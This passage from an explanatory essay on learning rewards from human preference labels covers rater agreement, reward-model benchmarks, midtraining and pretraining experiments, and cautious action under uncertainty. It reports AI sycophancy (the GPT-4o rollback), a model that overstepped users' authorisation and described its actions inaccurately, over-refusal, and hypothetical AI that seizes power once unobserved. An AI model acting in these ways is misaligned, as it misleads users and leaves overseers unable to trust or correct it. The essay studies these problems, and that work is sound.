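Most public datasets have one label per comparison, so they can't be used to measure how often two people would agree, but some developers have measured this. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. For HH-RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the hired raters.

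The rate at which raters agree narrows down the highest accuracy a reward model can reach but doesn't determine it, although people often treat the two as equal. Suppose that on every comparison, each rater independently has a 16% chance of giving the less popular answer. Two raters then agree 73% of the time, and a model that always predicts the more popular answer gets 84% of labels right. Suppose instead that 55% of comparisons are toss-ups and raters are unanimous on the others. Two raters again agree 73% of the time, but no model can get more than 73% of labels right. Researchers need several labels for the same comparison to distinguish these cases.

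On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues' reward model with three billion parameters correctly predicted 68.6% of new labels, and one with eight billion predicted 68.7%. Since the larger model did barely better, either accuracy is close to the limit the labels allow or the remaining signal is hard for both models to learn. High agreement among raters can also reflect a shared error, as it would on a question about glass if all the raters believed that glass flows.

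### Where reward models fail

Benchmarks avoid the noise by using questions for which their makers have established the right choice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) mostly gives the reward model one good answer and three bad ones, and counts a success only if the good answer scores highest. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on it, on average, than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs of answers.

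Part of the drop comes from the format, because a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly ranks a good answer above three bad ones only 73% of the time if its errors are independent. The format is closer to how developers use reward models, since optimisation also searches for the highest-scoring answer.

The weakest category was precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where leading dedicated reward models chose correctly only about 40% of the time. A single character can determine whether an answer follows such an instruction, and ordinary feedback probably contains few pairs of answers that differ only in that respect. Several of the same models scored around 90% on safety, so neural networks can learn to prefer safe answers, and those trained on LMArena votes evidently learned the opposite preference.

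High benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a reward model will predict the judgements of a particular group of people accurately. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from, was built from public preference data and ranked among the best small reward models of its time. It correctly predicted 64% of the choices in Community Alignment.

### Sycophancy as something the labels reward

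Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced part of chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear to human preference labels. They had a language model describe about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF in terms of features such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a formula to predict from these features which response people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. They also found that people, and reward models trained on people's labels, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a misconception over a correct one.

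This can happen even if no rater likes flattery. In HH-RLHF the rater is also the user, so rule 3 of the opening example, "prefer the answer that the rater takes to be correct", favours answers that agree with the user's false beliefs. A pretrained model can usually infer those beliefs from the prompt.

Movva and colleagues' comparison of datasets fits this account. In Community Alignment, where raters judge answers in their own conversations, optimistic framing that omits criticism raises an answer's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. On Reddit, where most voters are bystanders, a critical stance helps. Reddit differs in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

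On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began rolling it back three days later because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial by itself. One was an added reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer one point above an agreeable one, while the user signal scores the agreeable answer two points higher. The agreeable answer then gets the higher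 total score if the user signal has more than half the weight of the main one.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy and decided to go ahead. A trial of which version users like measures recovery of human preferences only in the weakest sense, and it can't expose an error that comes from relying on what users like.

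This is the clearest case of a deployed system learning from its labels to behave in ways its developers didn't want, but the causal explanation is OpenAI's judgement after the fact. The company didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the user signal, and it said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may sometimes have made the effect worse.

A more recent case offers even less evidence about causes. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing tasks rather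 than stopping early, and OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the regression. The public reports do not show whether the feedback contained too few cases in which stopping to ask was the right choice, training rewarded finished tasks so strongly that it outweighed such cases, or something else was the cause.

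## Experiments that widen coverage or change the prior

When feedback doesn't distinguish the target rule from the alternatives, developers can collect different comparisons or give the learner a prior that favours the target. Researchers have tried both. If several rules still seem plausible, the system can act cautiously or ask for clarification.

### Labelling the current system's answers

Optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. With *on-policy* collection, raters compare the current system's answers, developers update the system, and the cycle repeats. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can take far fewer labels than learning from a fixed dataset.

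Their main analysis covers chatbots of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting chatbot and $\phi$ is a known list of features. Let $r$ be the distance between the current weights $\theta$ and those of the target chatbot. The coverage factor $C(r)$ compares how much the features vary in the target's answers and in the current chatbot's, in the direction where the current chatbot does worst. It is at most $e^{2r}$, so this limit falls quickly as the chatbot approaches the target. After a batch of $n$ labels, the new distance satisfies roughly

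$$r_{\text{new}}^2 \le \frac{A\,C(r)}{n},$$

where $A$ depends on the number of features, the scale of the scores and the required confidence. A smaller distance improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the distance further.

As an invented example, let $A = 10$ and $C(r) = e^{2r}$, with a starting distance of 3. The table gives the guaranteed distance from the target with batches of 4,000 labels.

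| Labels so far | New answers in each batch | Only the starting chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 12,000 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

Reaching 0.053 with only the starting chatbot's answers would take about 1.4 million labels by the same formula. The first column levels off because each update uses only the newest batch. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

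Convergence is fast only if the batches exceed a threshold proportional to the initial coverage factor. With batches of 400, the guaranteed distance after the first update in the example is 3.2, which is no progress. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to the starting chatbot's answers needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, where $R$ is the limit on the initial distance. On-policy collection needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger. Both label counts therefore grow at least in proportion to $C(R)$, which can grow exponentially with $R$.

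In a summarisation experiment, an on-policy chatbot improved quickly over five rounds. Another, trained five times on the comparisons from the first round, stopped improving early and then got worse. But the first chatbot learned from five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using new answers. On general chat, three on-policy rounds raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for offline training. Reward models supplied the labels in both experiments.

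On-policy collection can reveal a distinction that nobody had thought of. If a reward model overrates padding, optimisation produces padded answers, and raters can then mark them down. But this works only if the answers that raters compare differ in how padded they are. If the system pads every answer equally, no comparison reveals the mistake. An answer to which $\pi_0$ gives zero probability also never appears under any $\theta$. Nor do new answers correct raters' false beliefs, so raters who believe that glass flows will keep rewarding a system that agrees with them.

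### Choosing which comparisons to label

A program can look for informative comparisons instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) does this using *experimental design*, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements. In this setting, people compare pairs of runs by an agent, such as a robot. Each run's score is a weighted sum of known features, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

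For each pair, let $x$ be the difference between the features of the two runs, and let

$$V = \lambda I + \sum x x^\top,$$

where the sum covers the labelled pairs and $\lambda I$ is a small starting amount. The volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V}$, so a larger determinant means that the labels have narrowed the weights down further. The algorithm works as follows:

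1. Fit the weights to the labels collected so far, and train a reference policy for them.
2. Draw random weights around the fitted ones, with more variation in directions that the labels have measured poorly.
3. Train a policy for the random weights, and pair one of its runs with a run of the reference policy. Do not ask for a label yet.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until labelling every waiting pair would raise the determinant by a chosen factor.
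5. Select the waiting pair that raises the determinant most, update $V$, and select again. Stop when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every waiting pair once would have given, or when there are as many questions as waiting pairs.
6. Ask people for all the selected labels at once, and return to step 1.

Selecting a pair multiplies the determinant by $1 + x^\top V^{-1}x$. Suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix and there are 101 pairs to label. In 100 of them the runs differ by one unit of speed, and in the last they differ by one unit of safety. Labelling every pair once would give a determinant of $101 \times 2 = 202$. The program instead alternates between speed and safety and reaches $15 \times 14 = 210$ after 27 questions. The method allows repeats, so about half of these are the same safety question. Repeats are useful only if labelling errors are independent, so the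 program would have to ask different people.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the average loss per round falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, and that the number of question sessions grows only with the logarithm of $T$. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method performed about as well as training on the true reward, and it needed far fewer labels than versions that collected a label for every pair. The simulator's own reward function produced the labels, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with labels from people.

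This method cannot find a distinction that the features omit. If two runs differ only in whether the robot films a bystander, and no feature records filming, then $x = 0$. Selecting that pair multiplies the determinant by 1, the lowest possible factor, so the program assigns no value to the comparison that would expose the omission. On-policy collection at least gives a person a chance to notice the filming.

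### Combining kinds of feedback and environments

People can also demonstrate a task, correct an agent's attempt or press an emergency stop. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, express all of these as comparisons. Someone who stops a robot, for instance, prefers the run in which it stays where it is to the run in which it carries on. If the teacher makes no mistakes, each comparison rules out all feature weights $w$ for which

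$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\text{preferred run})-\Phi(\text{other run})\big) < 0,$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a run, giving later steps less weight.

With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights the most, because an optimal demonstration beats every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them down the most, because they can rank any two runs, even ones with different starting points.

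Even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Suppose every route through a building crosses the same amount of wet floor. No choice there depends on the reward's weight on wet floor, so that weight could have any value, including one that would make a robot seek out puddles elsewhere. In general, adding to the true weights any vector orthogonal to all the feature differences possible in the first environment leaves the feedback there unchanged, but may change behaviour in a second environment with other feature differences.

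The researchers choose where to teach by listing every distinct constraint that feedback in the training environments could provide. Their program repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, then picks individual pieces of feedback the same way. They tested this on 50 small grid worlds and 50 layouts with lava, holding out ten of each. The learned rewards led to zero loss on the held-out grid worlds and almost none on the held-out lava layouts, whereas the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left clear losses. When feedback was chosen at random, emergency stops gave more information about lava than comparisons did, because people stop an agent just before it enters lava, while two random runs rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

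Larian and colleagues assume a teacher who knows the true weights and how every training environment works. Their experiment therefore measures how much well-chosen feedback can convey, but it doesn't show how to choose feedback when nobody can write down the preferences. As with active querying, the constraints can't capture anything the features leave out. A new environment might still help in practice if it leads a robot to do something its owner had never thought to forbid.

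### Stating the target in words

A label has two possible values, so it conveys at most one bit. A 100-character sentence contains about 100 bits, even for a reader with a good model of English. If reading the sentence shortens the target's description by 100 bits more than it shortens a shortcut's, it can replace the million or more ordinary comparisons that a gap of that size can require, by the earlier calculation.

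A principle can also cover cases its writer never imagined. "Respect people's privacy" applies to whatever the learner's concept of privacy includes, but it doesn't cover concerns the writer doesn't have. A principle reduces the number of comparisons needed only if the learner adopts it, and a network may be able to recite a rule without following it.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with up to 110 billion parameters. *Alignment midtraining* continues pretraining on documents that describe the desired behaviour, before developers fine-tune the model on examples. The models' task was to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The researchers midtrained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter of fairness rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who always minimise cost. They then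 fine-tuned both models on 8,192 assignments for which the two motives give the same answer.

On new assignments where the motives conflict, the model given documents about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model given documents about costs chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had evidently changed the prior. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the first model followed the Charter 13% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

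Baines and colleagues find it surprising that so few examples could override 190 million tokens of text, but it is less surprising in terms of description length. The Charter takes only about 200 words to state, so most of that text repeats the same information. For a learner that expects 1% errors, 164 consistent separating examples carry over 1,000 bits of evidence. An ideal learner should give up a prior given that much evidence, if the examples are right. The result is worrying because examples may be wrong, and consistent mistakes in 2% of the data could override a well-written principle. In conversation, the model with the 2% of cost examples still endorsed the Charter about as often as the other Charter model, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

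Principles without examples had a weaker effect. In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples followed the Charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank further when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying the two clauses. In a test with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules *less* often after fine-tuning on the others.

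Other groups have reported better results. According to Baines and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2026) found that midtraining on a written specification shapes how models generalise from later examples. Researchers at Anthropic found that documents about its constitution improved behaviour on new tasks, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in deliberately simple settings, and they expect AI companies to have more effective methods. Their experiments show that the benefit is fragile under some ordinary conditions, but it could still be real under others.

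### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also intervene earlier, during pretraining. The text that language models learn from discusses AI systems a great deal, often describing systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn from it how AI systems usually behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers gave two of the models extra synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. For another model, the researchers filtered out most text about AI.

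They then gave the models scenarios with two actions to choose from, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second set, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Textbook situations |
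|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Both models were then given the same fine-tuning for safety and helpfulness, and a prompt asking them to behave that way. On the first set, the rate was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model pretrained with added documents about good behaviour. Adding these documents only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of the benefit.

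The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers. But both sets consist of short multiple-choice questions about AI safety, and picking the good option is very different from behaving well during a complicated task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test of whether the effect carries over from one to the other. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then trained it to reason, without any safety training. On the original questions, the versions still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In realistic conversations, both good and bad documents tended to improve behaviour, and neither kind was consistently better. In tasks where the model acted on its own, the versions showed no clear difference on average.

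The two results are compatible, because OpenAI used far less synthetic text, added it only after pretraining and then applied a different kind of training. But the effect on the questions is at best weak evidence for an effect on how a deployed system behaves.

### Can data that fit both hypotheses change their odds?

Critics of pretraining interventions object that, by Bayes' rule, data can't change the odds between two hypotheses that give it the same probability. The same problem arises with a shortcut that fits every label. Let $A$ be a system that always behaves well and $B$ one that behaves well until it is sure that nobody can stop it. A story about a helpful AI might be equally likely under both, in which case even a million such stories wouldn't change the odds between them.

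The mathematics is right, but the premise holds for fewer pairs of hypotheses than it may seem. The Charter documents described the dispatchers' motives, so they were evidence about which motive to adopt even though the later examples were not. Stories can likewise describe an AI that passes up real opportunities to take power, whereas system $B$ would take them. The objection still fully applies to a rival that agrees with the target on everything developers could ever write down or test, and differs only in a situation they can't foresee or reproduce.

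Actual training also departs from Bayes' rule. Baines and colleagues trained a model with 26 billion parameters on assignments for which both motives give the same answer. With ordinary fine-tuning, reading the Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was 8 points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. An ideal Bayesian learner's odds would not depend on the training method if the data were equally uninformative.

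One possible explanation is that finding the cheapest crew is easier than applying the Charter's rules. A model that tries to apply the rules makes more mistakes and so earns less reward, even though either motive would earn the same reward if carried out perfectly. In that case, data that seem neutral to the designers favour whichever motive the network can carry out more reliably.

Tice and colleagues found another departure from Bayes' rule. After fine-tuning, their model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to represent bad behaviour more clearly, which made that behaviour easier to train away. So the objection doesn't prove that such interventions are useless in practice. But nobody can yet predict which way these departures will go, and in the Charter experiment the shift went against the motive the model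 had learned from the documents.

### Acting cautiously where the data run out

If the data leave several reward functions plausible, a system can act on the uncertainty instead of betting on one of them. Suppose that for each answer $y$ we know a lower limit $L(y)$ and an upper limit $U(y)$ on its score relative to some standard answer. A cautious system picks the answer $\hat y$ with the highest lower limit. If every true score $r^*(y)$ lies within its limits and $y^*$ is the best answer, then

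$$r^*(\hat y) \ge L(\hat y) \ge L(y^*) \ge r^*(y^*) - \big(U(y^*)-L(y^*)\big).$$

The loss is therefore at most the uncertainty about the best answer, and errors about bad answers no longer matter. The cautious policy of Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, applies this idea to linear rewards.

But the cautious system also passes over good answers of unfamiliar kinds. If a routine answer could score between 3 and 4 and a novel one between 2 and 10, the system gives the routine answer, even if the novel one is worth 8. It may also refuse too often if raters have judged many refusals and few attempts to help with difficult requests. The usual penalty for differing from the starting chatbot is a cruder form of caution because it discourages all departures, whether or not the data support them.

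A system that can ask questions may avoid some of this loss. Suppose it considers $N$ rules, one of which is right, and whenever the remaining rules disagree about what to do, it asks a person who never errs. It then makes no mistakes and asks at most $N-1$ questions, because each answer eliminates at least one rule. If it instead follows the majority of the remaining rules and learns the right answer afterwards, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. For the million or so rules that fit into 20 bits, the first method asks up to about a million questions and the second makes up to 20 mistakes. These are worst cases, and a single answer usually eliminates many rules. But a class that contains an exception for every conceivable topic will keep producing disagreements, so a practical system has to ignore rules with little prior weight, which may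 include the right one.

Both guarantees fail if the set of candidates doesn't include the right rule. If a household robot's candidate rewards all omit privacy, they will agree completely about filming a guest, so the robot's lower limits will look reliable and it will have no reason to ask. Disagreement between reward models also fails to reveal an error when all the models rely on the same shortcut.

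Asking can even remove the right rule from the set. On the glass question, "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the answer that the rater takes to be correct" favor different answers, so a system that considers both rules will ask the rater. A rater who believes the myth will pick the wrong answer, and a system that trusts the reply will then discard the first rule. Asking helps only if the system asks someone who has checked the facts, or treats the reply as evidence about the rater's beliefs as well as about glass.
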